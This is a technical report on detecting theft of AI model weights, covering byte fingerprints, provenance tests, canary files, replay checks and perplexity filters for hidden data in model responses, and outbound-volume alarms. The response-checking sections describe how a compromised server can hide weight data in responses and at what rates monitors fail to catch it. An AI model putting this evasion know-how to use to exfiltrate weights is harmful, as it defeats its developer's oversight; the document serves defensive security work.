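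3. Keep the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost one if several tie.
4. Store the hashes kept, counting each position once.

Suppose the hashes are 30, 12, 45, 27, 8 and 51, and each window covers four of them. The smallest values in the three windows are 12, 8 and 8, so the software stores 12 and 8. Another file that contains the same stretch of bytes has the same windows and therefore the same smallest values. Two files therefore share at least one fingerprint whenever they have *w* + *k* − 1 consecutive bytes in common.

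On random data, the method keeps about 2 in every *w* + 1 hashes. With *k* = 64, the developer would need to store about 990 million fingerprints, or about 8 GB at 8 bytes each, to guarantee a match for any 4,096-byte stretch of the 2 TB model. Guaranteeing a match for any 64 KiB stretch would take only about 0.5 GB.

Schleimer and colleagues report that their plagiarism service seemed to produce no false positives, but matching against weights could produce some. Long runs of zeros occur in many kinds of file, so an empty disk image could match a model with zeroed-out weights. The developer should therefore exclude these runs from the index.

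Winnowing still depends on exact matches. Schleimer and colleagues distinguish discrete data such as text from continuous data such as images, where two very similar copies may have completely different bits. An unchanged copy of a model's weights behaves like text, but a copy converted to another number format is more like a photograph resaved at lower quality.

### Similarity hashes

A similarity hash gives similar values for similar files. *TLSH* (Oliver, Cheng and Chen, 2013) presents one that has since become a standard tool in malware analysis. The software slides a five-byte window along the file and takes six combinations of three bytes at each position. It assigns each combination to one of 128 buckets and counts how many land in each. For each bucket, the digest uses two bits to record which quartile the count falls into. With a three-byte header, the digest is 35 bytes long.

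To compare two files, the software adds up the differences between their digests. A distance of 0 means that the files are identical or nearly so. Oliver and colleagues tested the method on 8,766 pairs of similar files and 55,822 pairs of different ones, using malware, web pages and text:

| Distance counted as a match | Similar pairs found | Different pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 94.5% | 6.43% |
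| Below 50 | 65.3% | 0.52% |
| Below 30 | 32.2% | 0.0018% |

The lowest false-positive rate is based on a single pair of files. It is also the rate for one comparison, and a proxy would compare every outgoing file with all 400 shards. If the comparisons were independent, about 0.7% of harmless files would match at least one shard, or about 7,000 files a day on a network that sends a million a day.

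There seems to be no published test of TLSH on weights, and it would probably do badly because its digest summarises byte statistics, which are very similar even between unrelated bf16 models. The method could probably recognise that a file contains bf16 weights, but the alternate-byte test already does that with less computation. A digest of a whole shard is also a poor match for a small fragment of it.

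The methods compare as follows for the 2 TB model:

| Method | Stored data | Changes or data it cannot handle |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-file hash | 13 KB | Any change at all |
| Fixed 64 KiB blocks | 1 GB | Inserted bytes; fragments that start between blocks |
| Content-defined chunks | 1 GB | Small changes throughout the file; very short fragments |
| Winnowing, 4,096-byte guarantee | 8 GB | Dense changes throughout the file |
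| TLSH | 14 KB | Fragments; unrelated files with similar byte statistics |

For most developers, content-defined chunking looks like the best default, with whole-file hashes as a first check that takes little compute. Winnowing makes more sense where the inspection point receives only short pieces of data.

### Index size and Bloom filters

The size of a chunk index follows from the size of the model:

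2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 65,536 bytes per chunk ≈ 30.5 million chunks

30.5 million × 32 bytes per hash ≈ 0.98 GB

The index fits easily in a server's memory. A smaller inspection device can use a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. To register a chunk, the software derives several positions from its hash and sets the bits there to one. To check an outgoing chunk, it looks at the positions derived from that chunk's hash. If any of those bits is still zero, the chunk is definitely not in the index. If all are one, it probably is, although other chunks may have set the same bits.

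For a false-positive rate *p*, an optimal filter needs about 1.44 × log₂(1/*p*) bits per entry. A rate of 1% takes 9.6 bits, so the filter for the 2 TB model occupies about 37 MB.

A 1% false-positive rate is too high if a single matching chunk triggers an alarm. The example developer sends 500 GB a day, or about 7.6 million chunks, which would produce about 76,000 false matches. The proxy can check each match against the full index on another server, or count the matches within an upload. A harmless 5 GB file has about 76,000 chunks, of which about 760 would match, whereas nearly all of a registered shard's chunks would match. Lowering the rate to one in a million would increase the filter's size to about 110 MB, but seems well worth the extra memory.

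### Hashing speed

Wang and colleagues measured the speed of several kinds of deduplication, which uses hashing to find repeated data and stores it only once. On a 48-core server, deduplicating by whole file ran at 6,503 MB per second, by tensor at 1,350 and by content-defined chunk at 52. Chunking was slow partly because the software has to find the chunk boundaries one after another.

A 10-gigabit link carries data about 24 times as fast as the software chunked it. The proxy can spread separate connections across its processor cores, but a single core may not keep up with one fast upload.

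Sampling solves much of this problem. If the proxy examines a continuous 1 MB piece out of every 100 MB, it needs to process only 12.5 MB per second, and a 5 GB shard still provides 50 pieces with about a dozen complete chunks in each. This could miss a short excerpt, but it would be very unlikely to miss an unchanged shard.

### Tensor hashes

The detector can also hash each tensor as a unit. A safetensors header gives the position of every tensor, so the detector doesn't need to search for places to cut the data. In the collection that Wang and colleagues studied, tensors averaged 41.6 MB. At that size, the 2 TB model would have about 48,000 tensors and an index of only 1.5 MB.

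Tensor hashes also stay the same when someone renames the tensors, saves them in a different order or divides them among a different number of shards, because each tensor's bytes are unchanged. However, any change inside a tensor changes its hash, and the detector cannot find where a tensor begins in a fragment without a header.

### Protecting and updating the index

The hashes do not reveal the weights, because a 64 KiB chunk of bf16 weights contains far too much information for anyone to guess and check against a hash. But someone who stole the index could still test whether a particular file matches, so the developer should keep the index private. The developer can use a keyed hash, which requires a secret key to compute, and keep the key and the index on a central server that answers queries from the inspection points. The server can limit and log these queries.

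An intruder who deletes entries from the fingerprint index could stop the detector from recognizing the weights without affecting anything else. A digital signature on the index and a daily test with a registered file both guard against this. Registration also requires a program that can read every model the company owns. That program is safer if it runs in the storage system that already holds the weights and sends only the hashes elsewhere.

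The index covers only the weights the developer has registered. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and each may contain almost entirely new bytes. A thousand checkpoints of the 2 TB model could require 1 TB of hashes, or 37 GB of Bloom filters at the 1% rate. At 52 MB per second, chunking one checkpoint in a single stream would take nearly 11 hours, although separate cores can process different shards.

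Registration should therefore happen automatically whenever a training program saves a checkpoint. The developer can compare the list of stored weight files with the index every day to find any that the program missed. The developer should also remove the hashes of public models from the index. A company that builds on an openly released model may have unchanged chunks of it in its own files, and if the hashes of those chunks stayed in the index, every download or upload of the public model would raise an alarm.

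### How much survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. Engineers do this often, so it matters whether the original model's fingerprints still match the fine-tuned version. The best evidence comes from companies that store models and look for repeated data to save space.

Wang and colleagues sampled 1,742 repositories from Hugging Face, almost all related to a few popular models such as Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much of the 20 TB they could remove as duplicates:

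| Unit compared | Average size | Duplicate data |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk | 0.085 MB | 12.1% |
| Tensor | 41.6 MB | 11.1% |
| Layer | 306 MB | 7.5% |
| Whole file | 3,717 MB | 3.8% |

Whole-file copies account for 3.8 percentage points of the 12.1%, so chunking found only about 8 points of additional duplication, even though the collection consisted mostly of closely related models. This suggests that usually only a small share of chunks survives fine-tuning, though it doesn't measure that share directly. A developer that registers only its original model will probably miss many fine-tuned versions.

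The results for chunks and tensors are close because most of the repeated chunks were parts of repeated tensors. Some fine-tuning methods freeze certain tensors, leaving every byte unchanged. The main exception was repeated chunks from the embedding tensor, which holds the numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. Adding tokens changes this tensor's size, so its hash no longer matches, but chunks from the old entries can still match.

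The share can also be much higher. In one public repository of GGUF versions of Gemma 2 9B, chunking reduced 191 GB to 93 GB, and hashing by tensor gave the same reduction.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the original model unchanged. The original still matches its fingerprint, but the adapter contains everything the new training added, so a developer needs to register it separately. The 388 adapters in the sample averaged about 52 MB, so a rule that examines only very large files would miss them.

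Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning mostly changes the last few fraction bits of bf16 weights and almost never the sign. Changing even the last bit of a weight changes its hash, but a detector could compute fingerprints from the sign bits alone. If the weights and the changes both follow bell curves and a typical change is 1% of the size of a typical weight, about 0.3% of signs would flip, and a run of 64 signs would stay the same about 82% of the time. Most signs should also survive conversion from bf16 to fp8. The detector would first have to know or guess the number format, and nobody seems to have tested the idea on network traffic.

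### Changes that leave no matching bytes

Converting a model from bf16 to fp8 or a 4-bit format leaves no useful byte sequences to match, but the developer can register fingerprints of each version it makes. For the example model, the bf16, fp8 and 4-bit versions total 3.5 TB and need about 53 million entries. A version someone else converts with different settings would not match.

Compression and text encodings also change the bytes, but inspection software can reverse the common ones and compare the result with the index. An encrypted shard matches nothing in the index and falls under the policy for opaque data.

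### Fingerprints computed from the numbers

Researchers who study model provenance, meaning which model another derives from, compare the weights' numerical values instead of their bytes. The simplest method treats each model's weights as one long vector and computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

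Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compare this score with their own method, TrFP. TrFP runs both models on the same 200 prompts and records how strongly each layer changes the model's internal state *h*:

change at layer *l* = ‖*h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ‖ ÷ ‖*h*ₗ‖

It adds two related measurements, the difference between neighbouring layers and the total distance from the starting state, and then calculates how similar the two models' results are. These are some of the scores for models derived from Llama 2 7B:

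| Derived model | Further training | Similarity of weights | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million tokens | 0.999 | 0.9998 |
| Chinese Llama 2 | 13 billion tokens | 0.928 | 0.9995 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion tokens | 0.533 | 0.9993 |
| Llemma | 700 billion tokens | 0.508 | 0.9995 |
| Sheared Llama 2.7B, pruned | None after pruning | 0.030 | 0.910 |

Unrelated models had an average weight similarity of 0.034, so even Code Llama's score of 0.533 is clear evidence of its origin. The direct comparison does not work after pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, because the remaining weights no longer line up. TrFP correctly classified all 98 related and all 672 unrelated pairs in the main experiment. Its fingerprint of Kimi K2 takes up about 0.14 MiB, whereas the direct comparison needs all the weights.

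The method's own inventors reported this result, and their experiment covered only seven model families. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages rival methods that compare two models' internal states for similarity. These methods used a fixed threshold of 0.5, and one of them, REEF, labelled every unrelated pair as related. A higher threshold would have helped, although the scores of related and unrelated models overlapped. Tang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the similarity formula, which gave two sets of random numbers a score of 0.976. A corrected formula gave 0.001, but unrelated trained models still averaged 0.69.

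Other methods look for properties of the weights that survive rearrangement. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W* for each weight matrix *W*. These describe how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. The method reduces them to one number that measures how quickly the largest ones fall off. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant or reordering its rows doesn't change this number. It was also nearly identical for a Llama 3.1 model and Tulu 3, a version with further training. *SELF* (2025) uses similar properties and reports that its fingerprint of Llama 2 7B remained close to the original even after fine-tuning badly damaged the model's performance.

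Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, go further and calculate the probability that a resemblance is due to chance. Their method pairs each row of a weight matrix in one model with the most similar row in the other. If one model derives from the other, each row tends to pair with the row in the same position. If the two began training from separate random numbers, the rows pair in random order.

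The test found all 69 related pairs among 21 models. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2 70B. Reordering the rows after training defeats this test, so the paper proposes a second one that aligns the two models first. The second test works between different architectures but doesn't give an exact probability.

These methods are most useful in investigations, as the Miqu case shows. Investigators who find a suspicious model on a public website or a seized server have the complete file, can run it, and can spend hours on the comparison. A proxy may have only an 8 MB part of a shard. That is less than a quarter of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in bf16, which takes up 33.5 MB, and the eigenvalues of part of a matrix are not those of the whole. TrFP cannot run on a fragment. A developer should therefore compute these fingerprints in advance but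 reserve them for investigations.

Investigators should also check that a method suits the kind of model they have found. According to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), methods designed for language models were much less reliable on models that also process images or other media.

### Planted marker files

A developer can also add a marker file, often called a canary, to its model directories. The file's only purpose is to reveal that somebody has copied it. It might be a small text file containing a random 128-bit code, which an ordinary DLP keyword rule can search for. The chance of the same code appearing by accident in a day's traffic is negligible.

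The storage service can raise an alarm earlier, when an account reads the marker. If each storage location has a different code, the marker also shows which copy leaked. Legitimate backups and approved transfers will set off the same alarms unless the developer lists them as exceptions.

The marker's main weakness is that it protects the weights only if it travels with them. Somebody who copies a few shards may leave a separate marker file behind. The safetensors format allows extra text in the header, so the developer can put a code in every shard. However, converting the model to another format may drop that text. Encryption hides both the marker and the weights from the proxy.

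Some canaries can signal a theft after it happens. Pickle files can run code when a program loads them, so a decoy model in that format can contact the developer's server when somebody opens it. This fails if the thief's computer is offline or the loader blocks code, and safetensors files cannot do it at all because they hold only data. The absence of a signal is therefore not evidence that the weights are safe. But markers take almost no effort to add, and they may trigger the first alert when someone accidentally uploads a whole directory.

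## Checking whether model responses carry hidden data

A company can block unreadable files from leaving its model servers, but it has to let responses out to users. An intruder who controls one of these servers could hide pieces of the weights in responses that look normal. Fingerprints of the weight file don't help detect this, because the responses need not contain any of the file's original bytes.

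A developer can restrict the form of each response, measure how predictable its text is, or run the request again on a trusted server and compare the results. The last method, called a replay check, lets an intruder hide the least data but requires the most from the rest of the system.

### Format rules

The easiest approach is to limit what a response can contain. A gateway in front of the model servers can accept only a list of token numbers from them, then convert the tokens to text and write the headers and other fields itself. This prevents a compromised server from attaching a shard of the weights or adding extra fields.

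Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues also recommend that the gateway release a response only if it belongs to a logged request. They say it should send responses at a steady pace and pad or cap their length, because timing and length can carry information too. They add that users should not be able to choose the random seed or see the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens.

Hiding those probabilities offers some protection. In experiments by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, the attacker's accomplice needed them to recover the hidden data. The researchers note that Anthropic's main interface has no field for them, OpenAI doesn't list them among GPT-5.6's features, and Google has deprecated them for Gemini 3.x. They also warn that an attacker could still send data out without the probabilities, but at a lower rate.

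These rules still let the server choose the tokens. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits, and a 500-token response can carry at most about 1.1 KB. The 2 TB model would fit in about 1.8 billion such responses, which a service with a billion sessions a month could send in under two months. However, responses that used all of this capacity would be gibberish, which software can detect.

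### The perplexity filter

A language model assigns a probability *pᵢ* to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one measure of how unpredictable the text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

where *N* is the number of tokens. If four tokens have probabilities of ½, ¼, ½ and ¼, the perplexity is about 2.8, as if the model had chosen among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. With a small model, ordinary prose usually scores in the tens. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would score around 50,000 or higher.

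Karvonen's 2024 proposal to hold back improbable text relies on a small language model, which takes little compute to run compared with the model it protects. The small model could also score responses after they are sent. This would spare users the delay, but the filter could then only raise alarms rather than hold responses back.

He argued that the filter could make many mistakes without doing harm. If the data centre released 100 MB of flagged responses a day, a thief would need 20,000 days to get 2 TB out. But the developer in the earlier example sends 400 GB of responses a day, so the filter could flag only 0.025% of that volume if all flagged responses were to be released. That limit is hard to meet when users ask for passwords, unusual code or lists of random numbers, all of which are hard to predict.

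A commenter on the proposal objected that an attacker who controls how the model picks its tokens can hide data in text that still reads naturally. The commenter argued that low perplexity only means a text is compressible, so the developer might as well compress it and limit how many bits leave.

Compression limits hidden data more tightly than a perplexity filter, as an invented example shows. Suppose honest responses have an average perplexity of 8, so a compressor based on the small model needs log₂ 8 = 3 bits per token. The filter has to allow unusual but honest responses, so it passes any response with a perplexity up to 64. An attacker could then hide up to log₂ 64 = 6 bits in every token. A daily limit on the total compressed size, set at the honest average, would allow only 3 bits per token, and a simple device could enforce it without judging any text.

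The commenter also argued that a shared random seed would reduce the number of bits the data centre needs to send. If a model picks at random between two equally likely words, an ordinary compressor uses one bit to record the choice. A receiver with the same seed can reproduce the choice, so the data centre needs to send only enough bits to correct for the difference between the large model's probabilities and the small model's. A perplexity filter has to allow for the random choices as well.

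Karvonen replied that the two can be combined, and that his filter works best against an attacker who controls only some of the data centre's machines. He said that even an attacker with a copy of the filter's model would have to hide less data in each response. According to him, coworkers had found a major trade-off between how natural a text looks and how much data it can hide, but he had no figures.

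The reply makes a fair case for adding a filter but doesn't address the point about the firmer bound. The filter's real advantage may be that it is easy to install. Compression needs a trusted machine outside the protected network to decompress every response before the user can read it, whereas a filter doesn't change how responses are delivered. Both methods are harder to apply to images and audio, which Karvonen suggested weak models might compress and filter.

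### How a replay check works

A replay check tests whether a response is the one the model should have produced, whereas a perplexity filter can show only that the response is plausible. Replay is possible because a model's random choices come from a number generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed.

In a common sampling method called Gumbel-max, the model gives each candidate token a score. The software divides the score by the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the output is, adds a random number derived from the seed, and picks the token with the highest total. With a temperature of 1, the next word might be decided like this:

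| Token | Model's score | Seeded random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| grey | 1.28 | 1.01 | 2.29 |

The server should return "blue". Anyone with the model, the preceding text, the settings and the seed can calculate this independently. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues turn the idea into a routine check:

1. The gateway logs every request and response, along with the seed, the settings and the version of the model.
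2. A separate, trusted server picks some of the logged responses at random.
3. It runs the model once over the request and the response together, which gives the scores for every position.
4. It adds the seeded random numbers and works out which token should have appeared at each position.
5. It compares those tokens with the ones the user received.

The trusted server uses the text that went out as the context for each position. If it wrote its own response instead, one different word near the beginning could change everything after it. Processing all positions in a single pass uses the hardware roughly three to five times as efficiently as generating the text.

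### Why honest servers disagree

An honest server will sometimes return a different token from the one the replay produces, because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Between 256 and 512, the bf16 format can represent only even whole numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Therefore (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Graphics processors usually add in a more precise format, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

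The order of additions depends on the type of processor and on how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but if one shifts a score by 0.02, the replay in the example above returns "grey". In mixture-of-experts models, they can also change which expert sub-networks run.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched when they fixed the seed. They also sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times and arranged the responses in a tree that branched wherever responses diverged. About 95% of the points in the tree had a single continuation, compared with 99.8% when they ran the same experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on their own hardware.

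Requests for random output don't defeat the check, although they would confuse a perplexity filter. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers described giving Llama 3.3 70B a list of 99 random numbers and asking for one more at temperature zero. Ten attempts produced only two answers, 269 and 982.

*DiFR* (2025), a companion paper by largely the same group, treats the comparison as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the server followed its specification and harmless numerical noise explains every difference. The alternative is that the server deviated, such as by changing the weights, number format or temperature. A misconfigured server also fails the check, so a failure doesn't prove theft. In *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, the method wrongly flagged legitimate 4-bit versions of three small models because the trusted reference ran at full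 precision. The replay therefore has to use the same number format as the server.

### Limiting what an attacker can hide

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues wanted to limit how much data a response could hide, whatever the hiding method. For each token, they estimated how likely an honest server would be to return it, given the seed and a normal amount of numerical noise. They counted the tokens that the check would accept at each position. If the check accepts only one token, that position can't carry hidden data, and if it accepts two, the position can carry at most one bit.

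The likelihood score alone was wrong too often, giving about 0.1% of honest tokens on Qwen3-30B-A3B the worst possible rating. The researchers therefore added a second criterion, the token's rank among the model's choices before the random numbers are applied. An unlikely token counts as "suspicious" if it ranks near the top and "dangerous" if it doesn't.

The tests covered four models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B), using 500 prompts from real conversations and responses of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the data an attacker could hide to under 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, while flagging about 0.01% of honest tokens as dangerous. At that rate, stealing a 2 TB model through 400 GB of daily responses would take at least 1,000 days instead of five. Results were slightly worse with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

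The limit probably overstates how much an attacker could leak, since it assumes an outside accomplice who knows the model's exact probabilities. But it holds only if the developer prevents the intruder from altering the log, tampering with the trusted server, influencing the seeds or predicting which responses will be checked. It also doesn't cover other channels, such as the timing of responses.

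Checking only a random sample of responses takes little compute. If 1% of responses carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The researchers estimate that one graphics processor could check samples from about 200,000 that serve users. The check may still miss hidden data in a sampled response, particularly if the attacker changes only a few tokens in each one.

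The false-positive rate is measured per token, so the rate per response is much higher. At 0.01% per token, a 500-token response has about a 5% chance of containing at least one token that the check wrongly flags as dangerous. A developer that checked a million such responses a day and raised an alarm for each flagged one would get nearly 50,000 false alarms.

### Adding up evidence across responses

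Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues deliberately did not specify how to combine token scores into an alarm. Repeating an ordinary test after every response doesn't work, because even with a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm over 250 honest responses is about 92%.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues address this with an e-process, a running score that the monitor can check after every response without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm. When a token differs from the replay, its effect on the score depends on how close the decision between tokens was. In the "blue" and "grey" example, the two totals differ by 0.01, so a mismatch there is weak evidence of hidden data. Across their four models, honestly generated tokens differed from the replay in roughly 10% to 40% of the closest decisions but in fewer than 0.1% of the clearest ones.

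For each of seven minimum gaps, the monitor records whether the response contains at least one wrong token with a gap at least that large. To measure how often this happens on an honest server, the researchers collected 250 honest responses per model, using 125 to choose the minimum gaps and 125 to measure the rates. To be safe, they replaced each measured rate with a high estimate, *q*. Even an event that never occurred in 125 responses gets a *q* of about 5.6%. With 12,500 responses, *q* would be about 0.06%, so collecting more honest data should make the monitor more sensitive.

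The running score for each gap starts at 1. After every response, the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The number λ works like the size of a bet. The monitor sets it from earlier responses only and raises it when the event has been occurring more often than *q*.

Suppose *q* is 0.1 and λ is 5. An event multiplies the score by 5.5, and a response without one halves it. If an honest server triggers the event 10% of the time, the average multiplier is

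0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. If a compromised server triggers it 40% of the time, two events and three quiet responses multiply the score by about 3.8, and it keeps climbing. The monitor averages the seven scores and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200.

A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200. The same result, Ville's inequality, limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5% over unlimited time. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the possibility that one of the *q* values is too low, for a total of 1%.

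### Results against two attackers

For each setting, the researchers drew 1,000 streams of 250 responses at random from a separate set of 250. They tested a weaker attacker, who doesn't know the seed, and a stronger one, who does. Knowing the seed lets the stronger attacker limit the changes to close decisions, where an honest server might also have differed. They ran the stronger attacker at three rates, and the table gives only the highest.

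| Model | Honest responses with a wrong token | Weaker attacker: median responses before alarm | Stronger attacker: hidden bits per token | Stronger attacker: streams flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.2% | 6 | 0.0357 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87.2% | 10 | 0.0464 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.2% | 9 | 0.0474 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.8% | 14 | 0.0304 | 0% |

The monitor flagged every stream from the weaker attacker and none from the honest servers. Against the stronger attacker, its success depended on the rate and the model. On Qwen3-32B, it caught every stream at 0.0258 bits per token but only 5.6% at 0.0103. It caught almost no streams on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and their honest versions also produced more wrong tokens in clear decisions, which made the attacker harder to detect. Four models are too few to establish that the architecture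 is the cause.

The researchers also tried a simpler alarm that goes off at the first token the 2025 method classifies as dangerous. It missed every stream from the weaker attacker, whose tokens ranked too high to count as dangerous, and went off on 98.4% to 100% of the honest streams. These false alarms are no surprise, since a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token would wrongly flag about five of the roughly 52,000 tokens in Llama's honest test set. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier paper, which never proposed this rule, but it shows that token scores need to be combined in a sound way.

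### What the 1% guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the server was honest during calibration and conditions stay the same afterwards. A new processor, a software update or a change in users' requests can alter the rate of wrong tokens, and the developer then has to calibrate again. Users can also change the conditions by choosing their prompts in response to earlier answers.

The experiments ran one request at a time. A busy server processes many together, and the changing number of requests is the most common source of numerical noise, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues. A production system would probably have more disagreements caused by noise than the table shows, which would make it easier for an attacker to hide data.

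The 1% figure also applies only to a single monitor. If a developer ran a separate monitor on each of 10,000 servers at the same threshold, it could expect up to 50 false alarms even with accurate calibration. Raising the threshold from 200 to 2 million would bring the combined risk back to 0.5%. Because the score grows by multiplication, reaching 2 million takes only about 2.7 times as many responses as reaching 200, so the stricter threshold seems practical. Using one monitor for all the servers would avoid the problem, but normal traffic from the other servers could then hide a single compromised machine.

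Missing a slow attacker matters less for the weights than for smaller secrets. If a token averages four bytes of text, 400 GB of daily responses contain about 100 billion tokens. At the 0.0304 bits per token that escaped detection on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 2 TB model would take about 14 years to leak, even if the intruder controlled every server. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 responses of average length in that experiment, and a running total of bytes would not reveal the leak either. A thief who already had an encrypted backup of the weights would need only the key, so a developer should keep these keys off the servers that answer users.

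## Detecting unusual outbound volume

A thief who wants the whole 2 TB model has to move about 2 TB, and encryption does not hide that size. Network equipment can count the bytes without decrypting them, so volume monitoring can cover encrypted traffic that content inspection cannot read.

A thief can reduce the total by settling for a smaller, less accurate copy of the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies this risk and discusses anomaly detection and limits on outbound data as defences. A byte count also can't distinguish a model from a backup of the same size, so volume-based detection depends on knowing how much each machine normally sends.

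### From flow records to an alarm

Routers and firewalls can write a flow record for each connection, with its endpoints, times and byte counts but no content. A defender can turn these records into an alarm in five steps:

1. Collect the records from every exit of the network. Copies between cloud accounts leave no flow records there, so they require the provider's logs.
2. Add up the outbound bytes for each host, account, destination and hour.
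3. Build a baseline for each of these, meaning the usual amount and how much it varies.
4. Choose a statistic that expresses how far the current amount is from the baseline.
5. Set a threshold above which an analyst gets an alert.

Some routers record only a sample of packets to reduce their workload. Sampling has little effect on estimates of large transfers. If a router samples one packet in 1,000, a 67 GB transfer still produces about 44,000 sampled packets, enough to estimate its size to within about 1%. Sampling is a bigger problem for methods that rely on the timing of connections.

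Flow records identify machines by network address, which may belong to a different laptop tomorrow, and they don't name the user, so the defender has to combine them with the device inventory and login records. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested the value of this information in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Without the device inventory, a detector that combined weak signals raised 64% more false alarms, because it treated a person's laptop and account as unrelated.

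The simulation also shows why baselines should account for the hour of day. No detector that stayed within its false-alarm budget found the simulated thefts that were visible only as volume in a single log, such as reads of whole database tables and sudden jumps in replication between sites. Canale then added baselines for each account, table and hour, and for the bytes in each replication flow. These baselines found 29 of 39 cases without adding a false alarm. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alarms on nightly backups and missed 12 of the 14 replication jumps. The result is probably optimistic, because Canale designed the added baselines after seeing which cases the detectors had missed, and the simulated employees behave more alike than real ones.

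Destinations are harder to use. In *Analysis of high volumes of network traffic for Advanced Persistent Threat detection* (2016), Marchetti, Pierazzi and colleagues studied a network of about 10,000 hosts, which in one day contacted about two million outside addresses exactly once, partly because cloud providers use so many addresses. A connection to an unfamiliar address is therefore very weak evidence of theft. A baseline should be more useful if it groups addresses by owner, or by cloud account where a proxy can read the account name.

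A median is usually a safer baseline than a mean because one unusual day hardly changes it. If a site that normally sends 1 TB a day publishes a 2 TB model, that day raises its 30-day mean by 67 GB and nearly quadruples its standard deviation. An alarm threshold set three standard deviations above the mean would rise from 1.3 TB to about 2.2 TB.

### Daily thresholds and cumulative sums

A daily threshold compares one day's outbound bytes, *x*, with the baseline mean μ and standard deviation σ. A common rule raises an alarm when

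(*x* − μ) ÷ σ > 3

Each day starts afresh under this rule. A month of slightly raised traffic is no more suspicious than a single slightly raised day.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward. The method comes from quality control. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) defines the sum for upward shifts as

*Sᵢ* = max(0, *Sᵢ*₋₁ + *xᵢ* − μ − *k*)

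where *xᵢ* is the amount on day *i*. The allowance *k* is the excess that the method ignores each day, often σ/2. An alarm goes off when the sum exceeds a threshold *h*, commonly 4σ.

With a mean of 1,000 GB and an allowance of 50 GB, daily volumes of 1,090, 1,020 and 1,160 GB bring the sum to 40, 10 and 120 GB in turn. A day of 930 GB then returns it to zero. Small random excesses mostly disappear, while a steady excess larger than the allowance accumulates.

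*Distributed detection/localization of change-points in high-dimensional network traffic data* (2009) describes CUSUM as widely used in network security. The running score that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use for model responses limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas a CUSUM will eventually raise one on harmless traffic. The defender instead chooses the average time between false alarms, which depends on *k* and *h*, as *Change Point Models for Real-time Cyber Attack Detection in Connected Vehicle Environment* (2020) explains.

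### A 2 TB leak over 30 days

Consider a site that sends 1 TB a day with a standard deviation of 100 GB. An intruder sends out the 2 TB model evenly over 30 days, which adds

2,000 GB ÷ 30 ≈ 67 GB a day

or 0.67 standard deviations. The daily alarm goes off above 1,300 GB. If daily totals follow a bell curve, an ordinary day exceeds that level with a probability of 0.135%, and a day with the leak does so with a probability of about 1%. Over the month, the chance of at least one alarm is

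1 − 0.9902³⁰ ≈ 26%

Without any leak it would be about 4%, so the daily alarm will probably miss the theft.

The monthly total is more revealing. Thirty days of leaking add 2,000 GB, while random variation partly cancels out and grows only with the square root of the number of days:

100 GB × √30 ≈ 548 GB

2,000 ÷ 548 ≈ 3.7 standard deviations

An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average monthly total would have about a 74% chance of going off, but only at the end of the month, after the whole model had left. The chance is lower if the leak spans two calendar months. If it starts on the 16th, for example, each month contains only about 1 TB of it, or 1.8 standard deviations.

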